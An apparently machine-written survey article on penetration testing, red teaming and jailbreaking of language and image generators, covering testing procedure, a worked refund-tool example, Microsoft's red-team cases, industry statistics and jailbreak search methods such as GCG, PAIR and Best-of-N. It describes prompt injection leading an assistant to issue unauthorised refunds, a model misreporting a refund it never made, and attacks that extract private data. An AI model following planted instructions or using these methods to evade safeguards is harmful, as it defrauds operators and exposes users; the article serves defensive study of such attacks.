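# Penetration testing, jailbreaking and related adversarial tests of language and image generators

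## What is tested, and where the methods come from

Adversarial testing of generative AI means deliberately attacking a language or image generator to learn how it fails. Developers do it before releasing a product, auditors do it on behalf of someone else, and academic researchers do it to publish. Their methods come from penetration testing and jailbreak research. Penetration testing is a practice from computer security in which a tester, with the owner's permission and for a limited time, attacks a defined system, proves which weaknesses an intruder could exploit, and reports them for repair. Jailbreak research developed around chatbots and looks for inputs a user can give to make a model do what its developer meant to prevent. Both are now popularly called "red teaming", a term that also covers many other activities.

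Testing is especially important for language and image generators because nobody can prove them secure. Cryptographers can prove that some schemes are secure under stated conditions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, points out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Engineers adopt a defence because it seems to work, and the next attack may undo it.

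### The parts of a target system

A retailer might put an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions, read the emails they send, issue refunds through a software tool and make product pictures. The chat window that customers see depends on a stack of parts, often from several companies.

The most basic thing tested is the model, a neural network that a developer trains on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This pre-training gives the model broad abilities, including some that the developer does not want people to use. In one common method of further training, people write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Refusal training is the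 part of this further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It makes the model less likely to use the unwanted abilities but does not necessarily remove them, so attackers can try to bring them back.

The retailer rents such a model and adds a system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that the software places before the customer's message. These instructions might set the tone and limit refunds to recent orders. The software may also fetch documents, such as the returns policy or the customer's email, and add them to the same input. Filters, often models themselves, screen the request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the customer. To use a tool, the model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. A system that works in this loop is called an agent.

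Many of this design's weaknesses arise because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The retailer's rules, the customer's question and the contents of an email all arrive as text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A refund limit written only into the system prompt is therefore not guaranteed to hold. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit that works on software security, recommends bypassing the model and sending crafted tool commands to the access-control layer, to check whether that layer enforces the limit.

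An image generator is built similarly, with a trained model that turns a description into a picture, instructions that the application adds, and filters on both the text and the finished image.

The target system is everything a test attacks, including the model and any filters, instructions, tools and software around it. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful output or action, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on accounts. A researcher who attacks a bare model through its developer's programming interface and a consultant who attacks the retailer's website have different targets, even if the website uses the same model. The retailer's filter may catch an answer that the bare model would give. But if the model controls refunds, a mistake that would be harmless in the bare model can lose the retailer money.

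### Attackers, their goals and their access

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative systems by the attacker's goal. Three of the goals are familiar from computer security. An attack on availability stops other people from using the service, for instance through an email containing instructions for a long, pointless task. An attack on integrity makes the system serve the attacker's purpose, such as issuing a refund that the retailer does not owe. An attack on privacy extracts another customer's address, the system prompt or details of the model. The taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around restrictions on what the system may produce. For example, someone might use the shop's assistant to write threats to a person who may never have visited the shop. A single technique can serve several of these goals, so knowing the technique is not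 enough to identify what the attacker gained.

AI 100-2 covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It deliberately leaves attacks on the hosting platform to older security taxonomies, so it does not cover an unpatched web server running the assistant, even though such a server can also leak customer records.

A threat model describes who the attackers are, what they want, and what access and resources they have. For the retailer, one threat model might describe a dishonest customer with an ordinary account and one evening to attempt the attack, and another a fraud ring with hundreds of accounts and a programmer. The assistant could resist the customer but not the ring, so calling it "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. Google describes a red team of hackers who copy the motives, strategies and preferred tools of particular adversaries,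 from nation states to malicious insiders.

Access has two sides, what an attacker can touch and what an attacker knows. On the first, AI 100-2 separates four capabilities:

- query access, the ability to send the system inputs and see what comes back;
- resource control, the ability to change a web page, document or email that the system will read;
- model control, the ability to alter the model's parameters, through a fine-tuning service or because the developer has published them;
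- training data control, the ability to plant material in the data from which the model learns.

Every customer of the retailer has query access, and anyone who can email the shop has a measure of resource control.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about these details and works by sending inputs and observing the responses. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. White-box tests examine the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to an ordinary user's situation. However, an attack computed on a model with published parameters sometimes also works on a closed model.

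Penetration testers use the same words differently. They call a test white-box if the owner gives them background information about the system in advance. If a consultant had all of the retailer's source code but only query access to the rented model, a security firm would call the test white-box and a machine-learning researcher would call it black-box.

### Where the methods came from

The oldest tradition is military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, with teams that played the attacker against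 classified systems.

"Tiger teams" did similar work for organisations that wanted their defences tested. Majumdar and colleagues discuss them under the 1990s, but the name dates back to at least 1964, when the aerospace engineer Walter C. Williams used it for specialists who searched for every possible source of failure in a spacecraft subsystem.

After the attacks of September 2001, security red teams went beyond isolated penetration tests and began to include physical entry and the deception of staff. Security practitioners have distinguished red teaming from penetration testing ever since. Penetration testers look for exploitable weaknesses in a defined system, while a red team pursues an objective by any route that works and also learns whether the defenders notice.

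Other methods come from machine-learning research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong. In 2004 two groups showed that such inputs could defeat the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found an efficient way to compute them with white-box access. They used the model's gradients, which show how each change to the input changes the output. An altered photograph could look unchanged to a person and still receive a different label. Researchers then proposed defences, but most of them failed. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against a particular defence.

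AI testers learned from this research to automate the search for attacks and to distrust any defence tested only against old ones. Criminals do not always use its methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector was uncertain about, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

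The remaining tradition came from the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a browser could try to get a capable chatbot to break its rules. Users found that they could sometimes do this in ordinary language, for instance by asking the chatbot to play a character who had no such rules. They needed no training or access to the model's internals. Because they kept no count of failures, the successes they posted online showed that a rule could be broken but not how often such attempts worked. Researchers later collected these tricks and automated some of them.

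The attacker's goal had also changed. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adversarial attacks, which mainly aim to produce a wrong output such as a false label, from jailbreaks, which aim to produce an output that breaches safety guidelines. A successful jailbreak may therefore produce an accurate answer.

### How "red teaming" came to cover all of it

According to Majumdar and colleagues, when ChatGPT appeared, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Less than a year later, in August 2023, the White House co-hosted a public red-teaming competition at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. Their challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem and to reveal a fake credit card number. According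 to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), US Executive Order 14110 and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then made the practice official. By 2025 the glossary of AI 100-2 defined red teaming as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. This definition covers penetration tests as well as organised sessions in which people type rude questions into a model.

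Soon after DEF CON, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, objected to the narrow use of "red teaming" to mean the kind of testing done there. In cybersecurity, a red team tries to break in as a real attacker would. The DEF CON participants mostly wrote prompts, which CSET, following other experts, likened to stress testing. The narrow use favours safety (reducing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defending the system against malicious actors). It leaves out thieves who copy the model or extract data through a connected plug-in, as well as AI systems that do not take language as input. CSET's practical worry was that a law requiring "red teaming" without defining it lets each company choose what to do, and a company may truthfully report that it has red-teamed a model that is neither safe nor secure.

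There is some evidence of how much exercises with the same name differ. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared dialogues from their own exercise at Google with dialogues from DEF CON, dialogues from an earlier exercise by Anthropic, and conversations that real users of a chatbot had flagged as bad. They grouped all of these by topic. The counts for four of the twenty groups follow.

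| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 359 | 1 | 70 |
| Gender and race bias | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| All twenty groups | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

Much of the contrast comes from instructions. STAR's organisers told many participants to aim at hate speech and stereotypes, and DEF CON set maths problems. That is a reason to read the instructions before the results, since three exercises under one name went looking for largely different failures. The last column is more awkward. Nearly a third of what real users flagged fell under advice and recommendations, which the red teamers barely touched. (Those users were talking to a different system from the ones at DEF CON, so the comparison is rough.)

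Majumdar and colleagues also criticise the timing of AI red teaming. Red teamers in the older sense question a plan before anyone carries it out, and would ask whether the retailer should let a language model near refunds at all. AI companies mostly attack what they have already built. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes the usual exercise in four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, and use the evidence to fix the model and test later ones. None of these steps requires a threat model. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a literature comparison that found the same gap across the field, with most work on prompt-based jailbreaks and little on who the attacker is. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) argues that treating red teaming as a cure for every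 risk comes close to "security theater".

The broad term has some merit, since real attackers ignore the borders between disciplines, and CSET itself thought the DEF CON event was a good way to teach the public why testing matters. But the term is close to useless as a label for a results table. For this reason, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare attack success rates, narrows its main discussion to jailbreaking.

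### What each test would look for in the retailer's assistant

Penetration testers would look for any route from what an outsider can reach, such as the chat window, web server or refund tool, to a loss the retailer cares about. A red team in the older security sense would pick one objective, perhaps stealing money through false refunds, and pursue it by every permitted means, including phoning staff, while watching whether anyone raised the alarm. Jailbreak testers would search for wording that gets the assistant to write what its refusal training and filters should block. Testers using adversarial examples would look for small changes to a text or photograph that make a filter pass what it should stop. With the image generator, testers would try to obtain forbidden images, such as a sexual picture of a real person. Prompt-injection testers would plant instructions in an email and see whether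 the assistant follows them against the interests of the retailer or its customers.

Suppose one such email works, and the assistant refunds an order that nobody returned. A penetration tester would count this as a serious finding, but a jailbreak tester who checks responses against a list of forbidden topics may record nothing, because a polite refund confirmation is not on the list.

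## Penetration testing and how it is applied to generative AI products

Security testers had an established procedure for penetration testing long before people began attacking chatbots. NIST described it in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for US federal agencies, though other organisations may also follow it. The guide defines a penetration test as security testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Testers often launch these attacks on working systems and live data, using the same tools as intruders. Most testers look for combinations of weaknesses, because two minor flaws together may give an intruder more access than either would alone.

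### From authorisation to retest

Scarfone and colleagues divide penetration testing into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, though they accept that others may group it differently. OWASP's procedure for AI systems adds a final step, retesting after repairs.

Before testing begins, the owner and the testers write a plan that specifies which systems the testers may attack, which they must leave alone, and what methods they may use. A company might exclude its payroll database because it cannot risk an interruption. If another firm hosts some of the systems, that firm usually has to consent in writing too. The plan also covers working hours, emergency contacts, the handling of confidential data, and the network addresses the testers will use, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack.

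Some tests also have rules of engagement, which contain the same information as the plan and authorise acts that the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a system. Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers before any intrusive test. They also recommend that the parties agree in advance what to do if the testers find that a real intruder got in first, including whether testing stops and who may restart it.

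In the discovery phase, testers gather information about the target, such as which machines answer on the network and what software versions they run. They compare the results with databases of known flaws and with their own experience. Automated scanners make this comparison faster than people do, but people can spot new or obscure flaws that scanners miss.

In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit each suspected weakness, and a successful exploit proves that the weakness is real. Often an exploit gives them only limited access, so they return to the discovery phase and use that access to look for a way further in. They can agree to stop before doing anything that would cause damage. For instance, reading one fictional customer's record may be enough to prove that an intruder could read the real ones.

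Testers report throughout the other phases by keeping logs and briefing the owner. Their final report describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends how to fix it. After the fix, they repeat the attack to see whether it still works.

A penetration test describes a system only as it was when tested. Scarfone and colleagues thought that one test a year might be enough, given the cost and the risk to working systems, with cheaper scans in between. That advice suits a stable network better than an assistant whose owner rewrites its instructions every week.

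### Scans, red-team exercises and bug bounties

A vulnerability scan performs only the automated part of discovery. It might report that a server runs a version of a program with a known flaw, but it does not try to exploit the flaw. Scarfone and colleagues warn that scanners have high false-positive rates. A penetration test costs more and covers less, but it shows which of the suspected flaws an attacker could use.

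Penetration tests are harder to distinguish from red-team exercises. Red teams are known for testing whether defenders notice an attack, but Scarfone and colleagues say a penetration test can also reveal defenders' ability to detect and respond to attacks, and they allow for tests that the security staff don't know about. The clearest difference is usually what the client asked for. A client may request a penetration test to get a list of exploitable weaknesses in a particular system, or a red-team exercise to find out whether someone could steal a particular thing.

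A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The owner sets the rules, but the participants choose what to attack and how long to spend on it. If nobody reports a flaw in one part of a product, such as a refund tool, the owner cannot tell whether anyone tested it. Penetration testers, by contrast, can list what they tried, including the attacks that failed.

Language models can now carry out penetration tests themselves, which is a different subject from testing a system that contains one.

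### What changes when the target contains a generator

OWASP's material on AI security testing concentrates on what the model adds, leaves conventional penetration testing to other guides, and recommends combining the two. In November 2025 OWASP (2025) also released version 1 of an AI Testing Guide, which sorts its 32 tests into application, model, infrastructure and data layers. The tests include prompt injection and the limits on an agent's behaviour, but also bias and hallucination (confident false answers), so a team that ran them all would be doing much more than a penetration test.

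OWASP also publishes lists of top risks. According to Respan, a software vendor, the 2026 edition of the list for language-model applications is dated 3 August 2026 and covers models that are components of an application. A separate list covers models that act through tools and keep a memory between sessions. The retailer's assistant both answers questions and issues refunds, so its testers would need to read both lists.

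**Planning.** The retailer can authorise an attack on its own website and refund tool, but it rents the model. As with any other firm's systems, testers need the developer's written consent to attack its servers. They must also decide where to run the test. AppSec Labs, a security vendor, points out that a successful attack on this kind of weakness causes real actions, which for the retailer would mean real refunds. Testing on a copy of the shop with invented customers avoids this, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that test copies usually differ from the live system, so testers can miss weaknesses. OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as in production. It also advises them to set minimum coverage beforehand and to report what they left untested.

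During discovery, testers can still use version numbers and databases of known flaws to examine the web server, but no database lists the mistakes in one retailer's system prompt. OWASP's testers start with an inventory of agents, tools, data sources and every route by which outside material gets in. For the retailer, this would include the chat window, customers' emails, the returns policy, the order database and the refund tool. For each tool, the testers need to know which account it runs under, what that account may do, and whether ordinary software enforces the limits or they are only written in the system prompt.

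Document permissions need their own test. When an assistant finds documents through a search index, OWASP recommends querying the index directly with different users' logins. If a search returns another customer's letter, the system has failed even if the model does not quote it, because that login should not have given access to the letter. Testers should also delete a source document and check whether a copy remains in the index.

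Before attacking, testers check that each control works in ordinary use. Otherwise they could not tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

OWASP divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers: the model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure (including passwords, keys and logs), and messages between agents. Testers try every route in, including emails that may carry hidden instructions, and they use the same interface as real users so that the filters apply. They test long conversations separately from single requests because a model that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth. *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities*, by the consultancy Kroll, describes prompt injection as an entry point that becomes more serious when an attacker chains it with another flaw.

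The model's answer may be poor evidence of whether an attack succeeded. A model can write that it has issued a refund without calling the refund tool, or call the tool and write something harmless. For attacks that trigger actions, OWASP considers checks later in the process more effective than scanning the text, so the retailer's testers would look at the payment records.

They would also have to repeat the attack, because a generator usually chooses each token partly at random, and the same input can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a tester reports a single success and the retailer's engineer sees a refusal on the first try, the engineer may close the report as a mistake. OWASP therefore asks for the steps needed to reproduce a finding and the rate at which it occurred, and warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it is rare.

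Under OWASP's guidance, a system fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. The report needs to record whether anyone noticed the attack, because an alarm that lets staff reverse a refund in time can make the risk acceptable. A repair may stop working if the retailer changes its prompt or the developer updates the model. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage software project, helps teams turn known attacks into automatic tests to rerun after each change.

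### The refund tool

Suppose the retailer sets up a copy of its shop with two invented customers, Ann and Ben, and a refund tool connected to a dummy payment account. The inventory shows that the tool accepts an order number and an amount. The tool runs under the shop's own account, which is allowed to refund any order. Only an instruction in the system prompt limits customers to refunds for their own purchases.

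The tester logs in as Ann and asks for a refund on her order, which the assistant issues. The tester then asks for a refund on Ben's order, and the assistant refuses. The control seems to work in ordinary use.

The tester tries 20 more conversations as Ann. In three of them, the assistant sends Ben's order number to the tool, and the tool pays each time. With the retailer's help, the tester then bypasses the model and sends the same command straight to the tool under Ann's login, and the tool pays on every attempt.

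An outside attacker may have no way to reach the refund tool directly, so the conversations are needed to prove that a customer can exploit the weakness. The direct commands show that the weakness exists because the tool does not check who is making the request, which left the model's refusals as the only barrier. AppSec Labs matches this kind of weakness to several entries in a standard catalogue of software flaws. Two that closely fit the refund tool are "missing authorization" and the "confused deputy", a program with broad powers that uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

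An automated test might have missed the cause. The *BOLA (Broken Object Level Authorization) Plugin* for Promptfoo, a testing tool, checks whether an agent reads or changes someone else's records, and focuses on whether the model refuses. A more cautious model could pass such a test even if the refund tool were unchanged.

The tool should be changed to take the customer's identity from the login rather than from anything the model writes, compare it with the owner of the order, and reject the request if the two differ. *LLM07*, an entry in an older edition of OWASP's risk list, recommended giving such tools as few powers as possible, checking authorisation properly, and requiring a person to confirm sensitive actions.

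For the retest, the tester sends the direct command again, with a few variations, and the tool should reject it every time. If the retailer had only reworded the system prompt, the retest would be much less conclusive, because a few failed attacks do not prove that a model-level repair works. If the attack originally worked in 15% of conversations and the new wording changed nothing, five further attempts would all fail about 44% of the time (0.85⁵), and twenty would all fail about 4% of the time. These figures assume that 15% was the true rate and that each attempt is independent.

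### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 of the company's products between 2021 and October 2024. Microsoft calls this red teaming, but it resembles penetration testing because the owner authorises an attack on a product and the product's developers repair what the attackers find.

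For each case, the team describes the system, the actor they imitate, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. Three of their published cases show how much this scheme covers.

| | Video service | Model that reads images | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | An application that processes video with generative AI | A model that takes pictures and text | A model that turns text into pictures |
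| Actor | Malicious user | Malicious user | Ordinary user |
| Techniques | Scan the application's services, then upload a specially made file | Put the harmful request in the picture | Describe people without giving their gender |
| Weakness | A flaw in an outdated component | Insufficient safety training | Bias in the model |
| Impact | Access to internal resources | Help with illegal acts | Pictures that reinforce stereotypes |

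A conventional penetration test would not normally include the ordinary user in the last column. Bullwinkel and colleagues include such users because a system can cause harm when nobody is attacking it, and they think harmful content is probably worse when it appears by accident than when an attack produces it. They plan operations by asking first what harm someone could suffer and then how it might happen. For the retailer, that would mean starting with lost money or exposed addresses and then choosing an attack.

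Microsoft set up the team in 2018 to look mainly for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fool classifiers, and in 2021 it still concentrated on application security. As products built on language models spread, the team increasingly looked for harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, while continuing its security work.

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that conventional security flaws are usually reproducible and explainable, and that their severity is fairly easy to judge. But when a prompt makes a generative model produce a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked, or whether everyone would call the answer harmful. In the image-generator case, one picture of a male boss and a female secretary would have shown very little, so Bullwinkel's team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by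 hand.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple, handmade attacks often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks need a lot of computation and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. They also target only the model, although attackers can exploit other parts of a product. In one operation, the team wrote all its prompts by hand. It used prompts in a language that is scarce in training data to discover the names of internal functions, then planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

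This conclusion comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not give success rates for the two kinds of attack on the same products, and their account covers operations only up to October 2024. Their advice to try simple attacks first makes sense for a test that imitates ordinary criminals, but it is less useful to a developer that publishes a model's parameters, since anyone can then compute gradients.

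The flaw in the video case had little to do with the model. The service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, that was vulnerable to server-side request forgery. By uploading a malicious file, an attacker could make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders could not reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. Someone who only typed prompts into the model would probably not have found the flaw.

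Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study from outside their own operations, in which Weiss and colleagues found that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the tokens. This weakness was also outside the model, and the remedy was to send the data more safely.

### How many findings are serious, and how many get fixed

Cobalt sells penetration tests and publishes figures on what its testers find and what its customers fix. It has an interest in showing that AI products are risky and that regular testing helps. The latest figures are in the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cyentia, a research firm, analysed the data independently, but Cobalt supplied the data and is Cyentia's partner on the report.

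Cobalt's testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language-model products as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Cobalt's more specialised *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), which used the same test data as the 2025 *State of Pentesting Report*, also put the AI figure at 32% the year before, but the two years differ on repair.

| | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
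| Share of AI findings rated serious | 32% | 32% |
| Share of serious AI findings fixed | 21% | 38% |
| Comparison figure | 69% for all types of test | 77% for programming interfaces (APIs) |
| Time to fix, for those fixed | 19 days | 36 days |

The comparison figures come from Cobalt's 2025 report and its 2026 report, *The AI Pentesting Pulse*. The 69% and 77% figures measure different groups, so they do not show a rise. The steady 32% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 2025 report used AI tests from 2022 to 2025, and if the 2026 figure covers the full five years, both figures include many of the same findings.

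Cobalt interprets the longer repair time as progress, arguing that customers fixed the easy flaws first and have now moved on to harder ones. That would fit the higher repair rate. But the company called the 19 days a mean in 2025 and a median in 2026, so the comparison is uncertain. Both figures also exclude unfixed flaws.

The low repair rate has more than one possible cause. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer attributes it largely to problems inside the models, which customers often cannot fix themselves. That is plausible for prompt injection, which accounted for 37.6% of findings in Cobalt's 2026 breakdown. It does not fit SQL injection, which customers can usually repair without waiting for a model developer. SQL injection was the most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 tests of language-model products,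 at 19.4%, ahead of prompt injection at 11.5%.

The retailer's refund tool is in the same position. Cobalt would probably classify it as "excessive agency", meaning a model has more power than its task requires. This category made up only 4% of the 2026 findings but scored 37.5% on Cobalt's severity measure, slightly above prompt injection at 34.4%. The retailer wrote the tool, so it can add the missing check itself.

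## Jailbreaking: what counts as one and how attacks are found

A jailbreak is, loosely, an input that gets a model to do what its developer meant to prevent. Counting jailbreaks requires a more exact definition, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets out.

It starts with a base prompt, P, which is the plain harmful request. A customer might ask the retailer's assistant to write a threatening letter to a neighbour. The attacker turns P into a changed prompt, P′, for instance by rewording it or adding text. Alternatively, the attacker keeps the wording and changes the system's settings, S, such as the system prompt or the amount of randomness in the choice of tokens. The target system, L, then produces a response, R:

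R = L(P′, S)

A judge J, which can be a person, a rule or another model, checks the response R against the base prompt P. The attack succeeds if the response meets the criteria, written J(R, P) = 1.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), use almost the same definition but add the condition that the model would normally refuse the base prompt. They also explain that the judge should look at P rather than P′ because an attack can alter the wording so much that nobody could recognise the original aim from the changed prompt.

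When a model has a filter around it, an attacker must get past both. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) counts an attack as a successful jailbreak only if the filter lets the exchange through and the model still produces harmful content. The attack fails if the model refuses a request that the filter passed, or if the filter blocks the model's harmful response.

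### Hard cases

Sometimes the model answers the base prompt without any attack. Xu and colleagues would not call this a jailbreak, because there was no refusal to overcome, while *Comparison requires valid measurement* treats it as the special case in which the attacker changes nothing. This is common because many lists of "harmful" requests include harmless ones. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to breach the usage policies of large AI providers, and 31% to 52% of them succeeded without an attack, depending on the model. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A tester who doesn't try the base prompts on their own will wrongly attribute such successes to the attack. If a base prompt is harmful and the model complies, that is a worse failure than a jailbreak, since it takes no skill to exploit.

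A model can also stop refusing but still write something useless. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) therefore separates how often an attack gets any answer from how often the answer is correct. Its tests on Llama 3.1 70B included school maths problems that the model had been told to refuse. Maths answers are easy to check, so the researchers could measure how much accuracy the model lost under attack.

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scale that runs from "non-refusal" to "operational". An operational answer must be relevant, factually correct, in the right order if it gives steps, and complete enough to use. The purpose of the test determines which end of the scale is appropriate. A developer checking refusal training wants to know about every non-refusal, even a wrong one, but someone estimating danger needs to know whether the answer works. The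 distinction hardly matters for some requests, such as a threatening letter, which has no correct answer and can frighten its recipient even if it is badly written.

Some attacks satisfy the definition, but the tester learns nothing from them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of asking a model to repeat harmful text the attacker supplied. They conclude that the field has no clear standard for which inputs count as valid attacks.

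Someone who has the model's weights (its parameters) can retrain it until it stops refusing. This is not a jailbreak, because no input defeated the safeguard, though the harmful answers may be the same. Xu and colleagues exclude retraining from their tests, along with pre-filling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Rando and colleagues point out that in research on image classifiers, allowing the attacker to retrain would make the test pointless, because the attacker could just train the classifier to be wrong. But for a developer that publishes its weights, retraining belongs in the threat model, and a low jailbreak rate is weak evidence of what a determined user could get from the model.

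Finally, a response can count as a jailbreak even if another model would give the same answer freely, because the definition does not refer to other models. If the retailer's assistant writes a letter that any free chatbot would have written, the customer has still jailbroken the assistant. The failure may add no harm, which affects its severity, but a count of jailbreaks does not record severity.

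Researchers have not settled these questions. *TRAP* (October 2026) still called for a clearer shared definition of success, because a judge has to distinguish harmful responses from incomplete and partly compliant ones.

### Single and universal jailbreaks

A single jailbreak works for one base prompt, so an attacker who wants a different forbidden text has to start again. A universal jailbreak is one change that works across many base prompts without redesign, so its inventor can post it for others to use. In practice universality is a matter of degree, and anyone claiming it should report the number and kind of requests tested, preferably ones that played no part in the search for the jailbreak.

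Researchers say a jailbreak transfers when it also works on other models. A universal jailbreak need not transfer, because an attack can work for every request on one model and for none on another.

### From shared prompts to a research method

The jailbreak prompts that early ChatGPT users posted online were often templates with a space for any request. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) took ten of the most popular from a public collection and tried each on 100 harmful requests. On average, the templates succeeded for 56% of requests on Vicuna, an open model, 20% on GPT-3.5, 17% on Gemini Pro and 3% on GPT-4. They never worked on Llama 2 or two Claude models. Chao and colleagues had picked the most successful templates, so a typical one would probably have done worse. Developers can also read public collections, which may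 explain some of the low rates.

Researchers added a fixed list of requests, a single judge and a limit on attempts so they could compare new attacks with old ones.

Xu and colleagues sort the attacks published since 2023 into seven families. Some attacks use the probabilities or gradients inside a model, some make small edits to the text, some use another language model to write prompts, and some spread the request over several turns. Others exploit a weakness of a particular model, such as poor handling of certain languages. The remaining two families use persuasive framing designed by people and mutations of existing templates. Most published methods use a model's probabilities or gradients, persuasive framing, or another language model.

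### How the searches work

In a manual attack, a person sends the model a message, reads the reply, guesses why the model refused and tries another approach. This requires only an ordinary account. An evasive reply also gives a person more information than a score of zero gives an automated attack. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that manual attacks still beat automated ones at finding the worst failures, partly because persuasion and role-play are hard to express as a quantity for a computer to maximise. Manual attacks take expert time, which *M2S* (2025) identifies as the main obstacle to running them at scale.

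**Gradient-guided search.** Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which looks for a string of tokens to add to the end of a request. The search needs a number to improve, and nobody has a formula for "harmful". GCG uses a substitute, the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing to help:

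loss = −log p(agreeing opening | request + added string)

The idea is that a model that has begun to agree will probably continue. Tokens are discrete, so the program cannot adjust them gradually. Instead, it uses the gradient to estimate which replacements might lower the loss, computes the exact loss for a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats. To find a universal string, it adds up the losses over several requests, and can also add them up over several models.

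The GCG attack computes its strings using full access to at least one model. Against Vicuna, it elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Zou and colleagues then used strings computed on small open models to attack commercial ones. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggested that the strings transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs.

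Chao and colleagues designed Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) to attack one model with another, using readable prompts and no access to the target's internals. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers and a judge scores the result. If the attempt fails, the attacking model is given the prompt, the answer and the score, and writes a new prompt. For each request, PAIR ran 30 of these conversations with up to three rounds each, or at most 90 queries.

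On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded for 88% of requests and needed ten queries per success, at a cost of less than three US cents. In the same comparison, GCG succeeded for 56% and used about 256,000 queries per request. These counts slightly overstate GCG's disadvantage, because it runs on the attacker's own copy of a model, where no provider can notice the queries or charge for them. PAIR's lower query count is an advantage when attacking a hosted service. TRAP, a later, related method, uses information from one request to improve its attack on the next.

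**Repeated random variation.** *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes a program that makes small random changes to a request, sends each version to the model and stops when one succeeds. In the versions that worked, the researchers found no significant link between the changes and the content of the request. Models shown the successful and failed versions could not tell them apart either.

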